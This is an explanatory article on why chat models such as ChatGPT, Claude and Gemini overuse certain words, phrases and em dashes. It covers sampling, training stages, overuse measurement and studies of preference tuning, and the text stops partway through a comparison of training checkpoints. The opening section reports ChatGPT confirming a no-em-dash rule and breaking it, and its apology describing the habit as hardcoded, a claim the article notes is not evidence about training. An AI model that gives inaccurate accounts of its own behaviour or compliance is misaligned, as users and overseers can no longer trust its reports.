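# Why post-trained language models keep overusing certain words despite explicit instructions

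## What is word overuse, and how does a chat model come to choose its words?

Word overuse is the tendency of chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, to use certain words, phrases, punctuation marks and sentence patterns much more often than people do in the same kind of writing. Well-known English examples are "delve", "nuanced", the pattern "not X but Y" and the em dash. These habits differ between models and change from one version to the next, and some persist even when a user directly asks the model to stop.

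A typical complaint appears in *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One user asked ChatGPT "for the 1000th time" to stop using them and pasted in the reply. It was a long apology that promised to keep fighting the habit, but the sentence explaining where the habit came from contained two em dashes. In another thread, *ChatGPT's failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user reported that ChatGPT had confirmed the rule several times and then broken it in the same conversation. In November 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now follow an instruction not to use em dashes, and had the chatbot write an apology for "ruining the em dash". That apology also contained an em dash, as Gizmodo reported in *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*.

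A language model may agree to a rule and break it in the next sentence. This would seem careless or insincere in a person, but neither description fits a model well because of how it produces text.

### Tokens, logits and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary of many thousands of entries. A common word is usually one token, a rare word splits into several, and punctuation marks have tokens too. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, notes that the em dash is just another token for a model, as easy to produce as a comma, while a person often has to make an extra effort to type it because most keyboards have no key for it.

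At each step the model takes all the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation.

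The computer scientist Mustafa Ocal, whom Drucker (2026) interviewed in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, explains the idea with a phone keyboard. Suppose that after "Tomorrow I will go to the" the next word is "gym" with probability 50%, "store" with 30%, "hospital" with 15%, and something else with 5%. At a temperature of 1, sampling gives "gym" half the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the gaps widen, with "gym" rising to about 68% and "hospital" falling to about 6% (treating the leftover 5% as a single word). If the software always takes the top token, it picks "gym" every time. A large model differs from the keyboard mainly in how much context it uses. For example, adding "My chest hurts" before the sentence makes "hospital" more likely.

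A model "prefers" a word in a given context when it assigns that word a higher probability than the alternatives. A word is overused when, over many contexts, these probabilities lead the model to use it more often than comparable human writers do.

Boggia (2026) also notes in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, an essay on the "Not X. Y" pattern, that a model cannot take back a token once it has generated it, whereas a human writer can draft, delete and show only the finished text. Models that write out reasoning before they answer can do some drafting in that reasoning, but they still generate the answer one token at a time.

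### What each stage of training teaches about wording

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers adjust in stages. The leading companies do not publish their full training methods, but open projects do. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, gives a representative order: pretraining, two further rounds of text prediction, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

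**Pretraining** trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. The penalty at each position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The model therefore learns only to imitate the wording of the text. If "delve" follows a certain kind of passage once in ten thousand times, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand.

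Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then drifts into calendar entries and scraps of web pages. A base model's word frequencies also reflect whatever mix of text its developer collected, so they are not a neutral sample of human writing. Post-training is everything developers do next to turn the base model into an assistant.

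**Supervised fine-tuning** applies the same penalty to example conversations, usually counting only the tokens in the assistant's answers. In Lambert's illustration, a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, while a fine-tuned one answers "Paris". The model still learns by copying token by token, but from a much smaller and more uniform set of answers, so it matters a good deal who wrote them. Often the writer was another model. Lambert describes a recipe, Tülu 3, with about a million examples, most of them synthetic and drawn from models that include GPT-4o. The new model is trained to reproduce any verbal habits in those answers.

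**Preference tuning** works differently. A judge, human or machine, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score $r$. The standard formula for the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

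so a lead of one point corresponds to winning 73% of the time. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It works on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

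In both methods, the training signal applies to a whole answer, not to individual words such as "nuanced". All the tokens in a winning answer share the credit, so a word that appears slightly more often in winning answers can become more probable even if it didn't help them win. Because the reward affects probabilities exponentially, a small advantage can become a large one. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style, which makes it an obvious place to look for the cause of verbal habits.

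**Later reinforcement learning** often replaces the judge with a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which took a small open model (OLMo 2 1B) through these stages, used a reward of ten times the checker's score, plus a mild penalty for drifting. With this kind of checker, a correct solution in florid prose scores as high as one in plain prose. But a program can also check form, for instance by searching an answer for a forbidden word, and then this stage can train the model to obey the kind of rule the forum users wanted. Developers also sometimes mix preference-based reward models back in, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in the last stage of training its R1 model, according to Lambert.

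### Measuring overuse

Word frequency is usually measured in occurrences per million words, as in Juzek and Ward (2025), *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. The overuse ratio is the model's rate divided by the rate in comparable human text.

In an invented example, "tapestry" occurs 60 times in 2 million words of model-written articles and 6 times in 3 million words of human articles on the same topics. That is 30 per million words against 2, an overuse ratio of 15 and a difference of 28. "Important" occurs 900 times per million words in the model's text and 600 in the human text, so its ratio is only 1.5, but its difference is 300. Readers notice words with a high ratio, but they read more extra occurrences of words with a large difference. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports both measures for this reason.

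If a very rare word doesn't appear in the human sample, the ratio is infinite. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, leaves such terms out of its comparison charts. The 34-language study instead adds one half to every count before dividing, which keeps the ratio finite.

The choice of human text for comparison matters more than any of this arithmetic. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found between 0.33 and 17.12 em dashes per thousand words in eight published essays, with an average of 3.23. A model that uses 9 per thousand would be overusing them compared with most of those essays, but underusing them compared with one. Boggia therefore computes the ratio separately for each genre. In small samples, Claude models used emphatic "not X but Y" corrections at about 2.2 times the human rate in speeches and about 0.2 times the human rate in informal question-and-answer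 writing. Juzek and Ward mainly compare a base model with its post-trained version. This isolates what post-training changed, but a word's rate could rise tenfold and still only just reach the human rate.

It also helps to keep apart the kinds of thing that get counted:

- Single words are the easiest. *Antislop* (2025), a study of repetitive model writing, found "flickered" among the most overused words of nearly all 67 models it compared.
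- Stock phrases can consist of ordinary words. The same study lists "took deep breath" (it drops the small words), and no single word in it would raise an eyebrow.
- Sentence patterns have open slots, as in "less like a … and more like", which Druck found about 105 times as often in Claude Opus 5's articles as in human ones.
- Punctuation carries no content of its own, so a habit like the em dash can turn up in a text on any subject.

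Patterns are hard to count accurately. Boggia checked a detector for the "not … but" frame against hand-labelled Italian text and found that 82% of its hits in model writing were correct, but only 17% of its hits in human writing were, because people use the same words for ordinary contrasts. These false hits inflate the human rate and make the overuse ratio look smaller than it is.

### What an instruction does

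A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages together and adds special tokens to mark whose turn each one is. The system prompt, if there is one, comes first. It is text from the developer or operator that the user normally does not see, such as the current date or (Lambert's example) an instruction to talk like a pirate. The user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies follow in turn, then a marker that opens the assistant's next turn, and the model continues from there. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's messages, but this priority is learned, like the rest of the model's behaviour.

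The instruction "Do not use em dashes" is therefore a handful of tokens in a context that may contain thousands. It changes the input to the calculation, and so the logits at every later step. Post-trained models have been trained on many examples of obeyed instructions, so the change usually makes em dashes less likely. Ocal told Drucker that a ban means "pushing the model away from the phrasings it considers most probable". But the em dash remains in the vocabulary, with a logit and a probability above zero. To rule it out completely, software would have to block the token during sampling. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study in which models play the word-guessing game Taboo, tried this kind of blocking and got almost perfect compliance.

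The promise to stop is sampled text too. Once written, it joins the context and may lower the probability of an em dash a little further, but the model can still produce one. ChatGPT generated the forum apology's description of the flaw as hardcoded in the same way, so that description is not evidence about how OpenAI trained the model.

A partial shift in probability is irritating in practice because users still see the banned habit often enough to think the model is ignoring them. Suppose an answer has 20 places where an em dash would fit, and the model uses one with a probability of 10% at each, independently. Only about 12% of answers will have no em dashes. If a ban cuts the probability to 1%, about 82% of answers will have none, but nearly one in five will still break the rule.

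### Default rate and rate under instruction

People often confuse two measures of word overuse. The default rate is how often a model uses a word when nobody has mentioned it, and the rate under instruction is how often it uses the word after being told not to. Either rate can change without the other, so a fix for one may not affect the other.

Freeburg measured how many em dashes models used per thousand words of essay, both by default and when told not to use them. The default rates were fairly close, at 11.51 for GPT-4.1 and 8.46 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt forbade both Markdown formatting and em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to zero and GPT-4.1 dropped to 3.86, which was still above the average for Freeburg's human essays.

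A compliance rate is hard to interpret unless you know how often the model would comply without the instruction. In *Don't Say It!*, the open model gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning switched off, followed the Taboo rules in 72.2% of its descriptions. When it wasn't told which words were forbidden, only 24.7% of its descriptions would have passed, so the instruction cut failures from about 75% to 28%.

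OpenAI's November 2025 announcement was about how often ChatGPT uses em dashes when told not to. In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo conceded that custom instructions (preferences a user saves for all chats) had not always worked, and gave em dashes as the example. She promised that GPT-5.1 would follow custom instructions more consistently over a conversation. Gizmodo pointed out that the default rate had not changed, and that some users were already posting counterexamples.

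The more recent change in Claude is in how it writes by default. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports Graphite's September 2026 counts of 0.015 em dashes per thousand words in articles by Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.92 in articles by its predecessor, Opus 5. Every model in the comparison got the same prompt, which didn't ask it to avoid anything. The Opus 5.5 articles still contained 2,548 other words, phrases and patterns at twice the human rate or more, and the counts don't show how many of these would remain if the model were told to avoid them.

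## Which words and patterns do models overuse, and by how much?

"Delve" was the first overused word to become notorious. In the two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the word spread through scientific abstracts, along with "underscores", "showcasing" and others that researchers had rarely used there. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) measured the change in more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

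They adapted their method from studies of excess deaths in epidemics. For each word, they took the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, extended the trend to 2024, and compared this forecast with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in about 28 times as many abstracts as forecast. "Potential" was already common, so its ratio was much smaller, but the share of abstracts containing it was about 5 percentage points above the forecast. Some words had also surged in 2020 and 2021, but those mostly concerned the pandemic. Nearly all the words that surged in 2024 were stylistic and would fit a paper on any subject.

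The same comparison gives a minimum for the share of abstracts processed with a language model. Suppose 10% of abstracts would normally contain at least one word from a chosen set, and 22% of the 2024 abstracts do. If nothing else explains the increase, at least 12% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with a language model. The true share is probably higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without adding any of the chosen words. Kobak and colleagues used this method and concluded that the minimum was 13.5% for 2024 biomedical abstracts overall and reached 40% in some groups of papers.

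The figure of 28 for "delves" describes all abstracts, including those that no model touched, so the overuse in model-processed text must have been larger. If a share $c$ of abstracts went through a model and the rest used the word at the expected rate, the ratio $R$ in the processed abstracts follows from

$$28 = (1 - c) + cR$$

$R$ is about 200 if $c$ is at its minimum of 13.5%, and about 90 if $c$ is 30%. These estimates are only a rough guide to the model's own use of "delves", since authors could delete the word if they disliked it.

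### Why some ratios run into the tens of thousands

Ratios for fiction can be far higher. *Antislop* examined 2,000 pieces that Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, wrote from Reddit story prompts. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text, "unsettlingly" 3,833 times as often, and "shimmered" 2,882 times. The three-word phrase "heart hammered ribs" (as in "her heart hammered against her ribs") appeared 1,192 times as often as in human text, and "voice trembling slightly" 731 times as often.

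These ratios depend heavily on how rare the words are in the human sample. Suppose people write "Elara" once in 100 million words. The model would then be using it about once in 1,170 words, which is clearly overuse. But if people wrote it twice in 100 million words and the model's usage stayed the same, the ratio would halve to about 43,000.

A sample also gives a poor estimate of such a low rate. If a word occurs once in a human sample, the true average for samples of that size could plausibly be from 0.03 to 5.6 (the 95% range under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events). The overuse ratio is therefore uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

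Sorting words by their ratio makes the problem worse, because it moves words that happen to be rare or missing in the human sample to the top of the list. If 10,000 words would each appear three times in an average sample, about 500 of them will be missing from a given sample by chance, and about 1,500 will appear only once. If the model uses all 10,000 equally often, the ratios for the words that appear once in the human sample will be three times too high.

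The choice of human text also distorts the ratios. *Antislop* compared single words against wordfreq, a general list of word frequencies in everyday language. "Stammered" is more common in stories than in news reports, so its ratio of 2,043 partly reflects the difference between fiction and other writing. For phrases, the paper used a closer match, Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books, but most Gutenberg books are old enough to be out of copyright and contain the clichés of an earlier period.

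The paper found that in some models, sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common as in human writing. This is the paper's least dramatic figure, but it may be the most reliable, because people use the pattern often enough for the human rate to be fairly stable. Readers also see the pattern often enough to be annoyed by it.

### Thousands of habits in current models

The most detailed counts for current models come from Druck's September 2026 study for Graphite. As a marketing agency, Graphite has a commercial interest in the subject, but it released the articles and the list of habits, so others can check the results.

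Druck collected 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT and had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each write 10,000 articles on the same topics. The prompts included no instructions to avoid anything, so Druck measured default rates. Druck counted a word, a phrase of two or three words, or a pattern with gaps of up to three words as a habit if it was common enough and had an overuse ratio of at least 2.

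The nine models had nearly 13,000 habits in total, 65% of which appeared in only one company's models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra corrected or qualified claims with phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply" about 12 times as often as human writers. Claude models made "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as human writers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to use formal transitions like "furthermore", and Gemini used intensifiers such as "absolutely" at 13 times the human rate. Companies' models also differ in ordinary vocabulary. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research in which ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" in text about diabetes, while Gemini tended to write "blood sugar".

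The 65% figure probably makes the companies' models look more distinct than they are. A phrase that Claude uses at 2.3 times the human rate and GPT uses at 1.9 times would count only as a Claude habit, although both models overuse it by nearly the same amount.

The habits also change from one version to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra did, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Some habits, such as the "goblins" in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, last only a few versions. The lists for Sol and Astra have around 3,700 entries each, and 45% of the distinct entries across the two lists appear in both, so about six in ten of Sol's habits persisted in Astra.

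The best-known habits are fading. Druck tracked 11 of them, and their combined strength fell by 21% to 50% across the three companies' models. Astra used familiar giveaways such as "delve" and "landscape" 29% less often than the human writers did, and em dashes 88% less often. But it had slightly more habits in total than Sol. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for certain well-known habits and try to remove them. This was a guess, but it would explain why the best-known habits are fading first.

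### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days after the study came out, and Druck added it to the comparison in an update on 1 October. The examples below come from the model's 2,548 habits.

| Kind of habit | Examples, with overuse ratio |
|---|---|
| Words of praise | "dependable" (23), "steady" (11), "thoughtful" (9), "meaningful" (8) |
| Transitions | "looking ahead the" (40), "adds another layer" (27), "what comes next" (24), "in practice" (7) |
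| Contrasts | "is more than a … it" (98), "rather than simply" (32), "not only about" (13), "instead it" (8) |
| Stressing importance | "this matters" (116), "why … matters" (92), "matters most" (12) |

Three of these entries involve the word "matters", and a reader might count them as one habit. The total is therefore probably higher than the number of habits a person would list, but we can still use it to compare versions. By the same method, Opus 4 had 3,746 habits, Opus 4.6 had 3,059 and Opus 5 had 2,666.

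Although the overall drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is small, some phrases became much less common and others much more common. Opus 5 uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful" 12 times as often.

Druck also calculated a divergence score, which compares how often the model and the human writers use each individual word. A score of zero would mean identical word frequencies. The score fell by 19%, from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, while the number of habits fell by only 4%. The two measures can differ this much partly because the count gives equal weight to a phrase used at twice the human rate and one used at 100 times that rate, so a habit can weaken a great deal and still be counted. Another reason is that the divergence score includes words the model uses too little, and ignores phrases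 and patterns unless they change the frequencies of the individual words in them.

OpenAI's models moved the other way, from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for its successor, Astra. Astra's overall vocabulary is about twice as far from the human articles as Opus 5.5's, even though Astra uses em dashes and other well-known signs of AI writing less often than the human writers did.

Word counts cannot capture every habit. To measure "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a plain statement would do, Druck had Claude Opus 5 score articles on 1,000 of the topics on a scale from 0 to 100. Human articles averaged 6.65, Astra's 7.91, Opus 5.5's 10.57 and Opus 5's 16.75. Opus 5 did not favour its own writing, but another judge might draw the line between flourish and plain statement elsewhere.

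### Fewer em dashes, but less natural

The em dash shows that a single habit may contribute little to the overall impression of a text. In Graphite's articles, Opus 5 used it about as often as the human writers did. Opus 5.5 used it 99% less often than Opus 5, far below the human rate.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, changed in a similar way. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports a comparison of the default styles of Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Both models answered the same 900 English questions with no added system prompt. Fable 5.1 used an average of 6.4 em dashes per reply, and Fable 5.2 used an average of about one for every 20 replies. Fable 5.2's replies were also 43% shorter, but this explains little of the drop, because at Fable 5.1's rate per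 word they would still have averaged more than three em dashes each.

Even so, the test gave Fable 5.2 an estimated win rate of only 25% on naturalness against its predecessor, which used many em dashes.

Other results from the same test suggest a possible reason. Compared with other models, Fable 5.2 rose from the 36th to the 86th percentile for putting the answer first and from the 60th to the 86th for directness, but fell from the 96th to the 47th on an index of how informative the replies were. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that testers found such short, direct replies clearer, but a clear reply can still sound unnatural. It's impossible to tell from this comparison how much the missing em dashes mattered, because length, directness and detail also changed.

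### What a fair comparison needs

Model and human texts should be compared on the same topics and in the same kind of writing. A model writing about hospitals will use "patient" more often than a general sample of human text does, which is no evidence that the model overuses the word. One way to match topics is to have models write new articles from summaries of human ones. Graphite did this in an earlier study of software that detects AI writing, using 100-word summaries written by GPT-5. The drawback is that words GPT-5 overuses may carry over from the summary into the new article, where they would look like a habit of the model that wrote it.

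Even a well-matched study applies only to the kind of writing it covers. Graphite's ratios are for web articles and may not hold for chat replies. They are even less likely to hold for fiction, which uses phrases that are rare in web articles, such as hearts hammering against ribs.

**Human text from before chatbots.** Newer text may contain model writing that passes for human. Let $R$ be the true overuse ratio of a word and $c$ the share of the supposedly human sample that a model actually wrote. If the model behind that text has the same habit, the measured ratio is

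$$R_{\text{measured}} = \frac{R}{(1-c) + cR}$$

With $c$ at 10%, a true ratio of 10 shrinks to about 5.3. With $c$ at 50%, it shrinks to 1.8, which would be too low to count as a habit in Graphite's study. At that level, no word could reach a ratio of 2, however much the model overused it. The 50% case is realistic for unfiltered web text, since another Graphite study, which Druck cites, found that models write about half of new online articles.

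Filtering out model-written articles would not completely solve the problem, because people pick up the models' vocabulary. 爱范儿 reports that researchers from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and other institutions studied more than 730,000 hours of podcast conversation and found that speakers used "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous" more often after ChatGPT's release. Comparing model output with recent human text would make such words look less overused, even if the models had not changed.

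Older text also has a drawback as a baseline, because language changes for reasons unrelated to models. If an expression became popular in 2024, a model that uses it in 2026 only as often as people do can still seem to overuse it when compared with articles from 2021. Kobak and colleagues partly allowed for this by extending the trend from 2021 and 2022, but that trend cannot predict which expressions will become popular later.

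Measuring how much models overuse a rare word requires a large sample of human text from many writers. A word that people use twice per million words would appear about 20 times in 10 million words. From that count, the true average is plausibly between about 12 and 31 per 10 million words, which is precise enough to tell whether models use the word 10 times as often as people or only twice as often. In 100,000 words, the same word would most likely not appear. Em dashes need a much smaller sample because a few thousand words may contain a dozen.

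But a large number of words can come from too few people. In Freeburg's eight essays, the heaviest user of em dashes used about 50 times as many per thousand words as the lightest. More text from the same eight writers would make their rates more precise but wouldn't show what is typical of writers in general. A single text can also distort a count, since one article about weaving can use "tapestry" dozens of times. Kobak and colleagues avoided this by counting the abstracts that contained a word, so an abstract that used it five times counted once.

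## Does preference tuning put these words there?

Preference tuning is often blamed for the overuse of words like "delve", and it probably contributes. But most of the evidence comes from comparing models before and after all of post-training, and the few studies that look at each stage separately suggest that many of these habits appear earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

The case against preference tuning rests largely on two studies by Tom Juzek, a computational linguist, and Zina Ward, a philosopher of science, both at Florida State University. In the first, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they tried to eliminate each of a list of possible causes.

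### The first study

Juzek and Ward started with 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and found about 7,300 words that were significantly more common in 2024 than in 2020. They worked down from the largest increases, setting aside words they could explain, such as "omicron", until they had 50 that they couldn't. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals. These "focal words" include "delves", "intricate", "underscores" and "realm".

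ChatGPT may simply use these words as often as its training text does. OpenAI has not released that text, so Juzek and Ward checked four likely components: PubMed abstracts, preprint abstracts, news text and Wikipedia. ChatGPT used "delves" 183 times per million words, while it appeared no more than 3.2 times per million in any of the four collections. Juzek and Ward concluded that training data was probably not the cause. But "boasts" was more common in the news text than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were more common in the preprint abstracts. More importantly, none of the four collections resembles the example conversations that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward listed those conversations as a possible cause but could not inspect them.

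To test the role of architecture and algorithms, Juzek and Ward compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, which share an architecture. Only the chat version has gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They gave both versions the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and calculated per-word entropy, which is lower when a model finds a text easier to predict. For the base model, entropy was almost the same for both kinds of text (1.616 for human text, 1.633 for ChatGPT's). For the chat model, ChatGPT's text was clearly easier to predict (0.886 against 1.051), so something in post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 shifted in the same direction, but by less than half as much. Because entropy was measured over whole abstracts, these results can't show that the focal words were responsible.

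In *Why Does ChatGPT 'Delve' So Much?* (2025), a Florida State University news article about the study, Ward drew the stronger conclusion that the comparison pointed to human preference data as a source of the models' word choices. Supervised fine-tuning could explain the result equally well.

Juzek and Ward therefore tested raters directly. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two versions of each abstract, one with at least three focal words and one with none, and 201 participants in India chose between them. If raters had taught models these words, participants should have preferred the versions that contained them. Instead, they chose the versions without focal words slightly more often, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.174).

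The word "delve" seems to have spoiled the experiment. In 15 of the 30 pairs, it appeared in the first sentence of the version with focal words, and participants chose the other version about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the version with focal words about 52% of the time, but with only 607 ratings in total, such a small lead means little. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. If so, their choices are weak evidence about raters who worked before the word became notorious, when the habit would have formed. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that the design was flawed because forcing "surpasses" into an abstract where it doesn't fit the content makes the abstract worse.

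### The 2025 experiment

Juzek and Ward's second study fixed several of these problems. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had two versions of a small model, Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, continue from the first half. After GPT-4o removed repetitive loops and stray commentary, they had more than 2 million words from each version.

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words |
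|---|---|---|
| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| "underscore" | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| "generalizability" | 2.4 | 78.5 |

Instruct used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as Base, but Base used it only once or twice. The evidence for "underscore" is stronger, with roughly 10 occurrences in Base's text and 275 in Instruct's. Some words are on the list by accident. "Radar", for example, rose 27-fold because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on topic.

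Juzek and Ward also counted words in the real second halves of the abstracts, to check whether post-training had only raised these words to their normal human rate. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did too. This is good evidence that post-training creates overuse, at least in this model and this kind of writing.

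Juzek and Ward meant the rating experiment to link the overuse to preference tuning. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, this time without asking it to insert particular words. They kept the versions of about 100 words and threw out any that contained one of the 21 focal words, so that "delve" could not interfere again. They scored each remaining version by adding up its words' percentage increases in use from Base to Instruct and dividing the total by 1,000. For 30 of the abstracts, participants saw the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions side by side.

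A few words have very large weights in the score. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, while the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7. One use of "nuanced" could therefore affect a version's score more than all its other words combined.

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. They excluded 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. The other 213 gave 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the version with more of the suspect words.

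A chi-square test gives a less than 1% probability that a lead this large would occur by chance. But the test assumes that all 4,039 ratings are independent, even though each participant supplied about 19 and each pair received about 135. If a few participants have strong tastes, or a few pairs get lopsided ratings, chance can produce a larger lead than the test allows for.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and pairs. It gave the same 52.4% with a z-score of 33, which they took as strong confirmation. However, that z-score compares the share with zero, whereas a preference would require the share to exceed 50%. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and so a 95% range from about 49% to 55%. Because that range includes 50%, the preference might not exist.

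The pairs with "nuanced" also fit the hypothesis poorly. Only 46.6% of ratings favoured the high-scoring version when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. "Nuanced" had increased more than any other word, so if raters simply rewarded the words that increase most, they should have favoured the versions containing it more often. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out to participants, as "delve" had, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and say that it needs more testing.

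### Other explanations for the difference

Even a firm preference would not show that preference tuning caused the increase, because Llama Instruct differs from Base in supervised fine-tuning, tool-use training and safety training as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that DPO was the most plausible candidate because none of the other differences was known to cause word overuse. This argument was weak even then, since hardly anyone had tested the other stages separately.

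The rated texts could also differ in ways besides vocabulary. Among the well over a hundred candidates for the same abstract, the version with the most suspect words may also be more formal or use more patterns such as "It's not about X, it's about Y". Juzek and Ward looked for such differences and saw no clear pattern, but they could not rule them out. A cleaner test would change only one word at a time.

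The study's restriction to a single small model writing scientific English is one of the easier limits to deal with. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, compared six models in genres from academic articles to television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human wrote next. They counted 66 features of grammar and style as well as individual words.

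The two Llama 3 base models stayed fairly close to the human texts, while the post-trained Llama 3 and GPT-4o models diverged much more. GPT-4o used present participial clauses (as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate. It used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs. The larger post-trained Llama model used "palpable" at 47 times the human rate. The base models also overused a few words, but mostly by accident. The smaller base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one document repeated the name 308 times.

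This is strong evidence that post-training matters, because the models were given a sample of the right style and the post-trained ones still moved away from it. But Reinhart and colleagues say they cannot trace the effect to anything more specific, since the companies do not document their post-training publicly. OpenAI has also never released a base version of GPT-4o for comparison.

Later work mostly agrees. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best overall. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) presents a collection of model-written texts that mirrors standard collections of human writing. "Testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in the model-written texts, compared with 7 in the human texts. The phrase is common in post-trained models and rare or absent in base models. The paper suggests this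 comes from supervised fine-tuning on text from other models, which would pass such phrases along without any rater choosing them.

But base models have habits too, and post-training sometimes removes one. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), the base version of OLMo-1B, a small open model, diverged on 18 of 24 stylistic features, and the post-trained version diverged on 22. Freeburg found four em dashes in about 8,200 words by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in about 9,200 words by the post-trained version. Four is a tiny count, but it shows that post-training doesn't push every model towards the em dash.

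### Comparing one stage at a time

The best way to separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning is to test the same model after each stage. Several 2026 studies did this with open models whose developers release the intermediate versions, known as checkpoints.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in answers from 12 checkpoints. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word", and recorded how often the answers at each stage matched the most common answer from 105 chat models.

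| Measure | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin "not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters, Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| Mandarin "not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters, OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| Share of answers matching the most common one, OLMo 3.1 32B | +31 points | +4 points |
| Share of answers matching the most common one, Tülu 3 8B | +17 points | −3 points |
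| "Serendipity" in reply to "Pick a word", OLMo 3.1 32B | +14 points | −7 points |

In Parikh's test, supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the change. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, it was the model's most common answer, at 14%. Preference tuning then reduced it to 7%, and reinforcement learning to 2%. Raters' taste for the word can't explain the increase, because it happened before preference tuning began.

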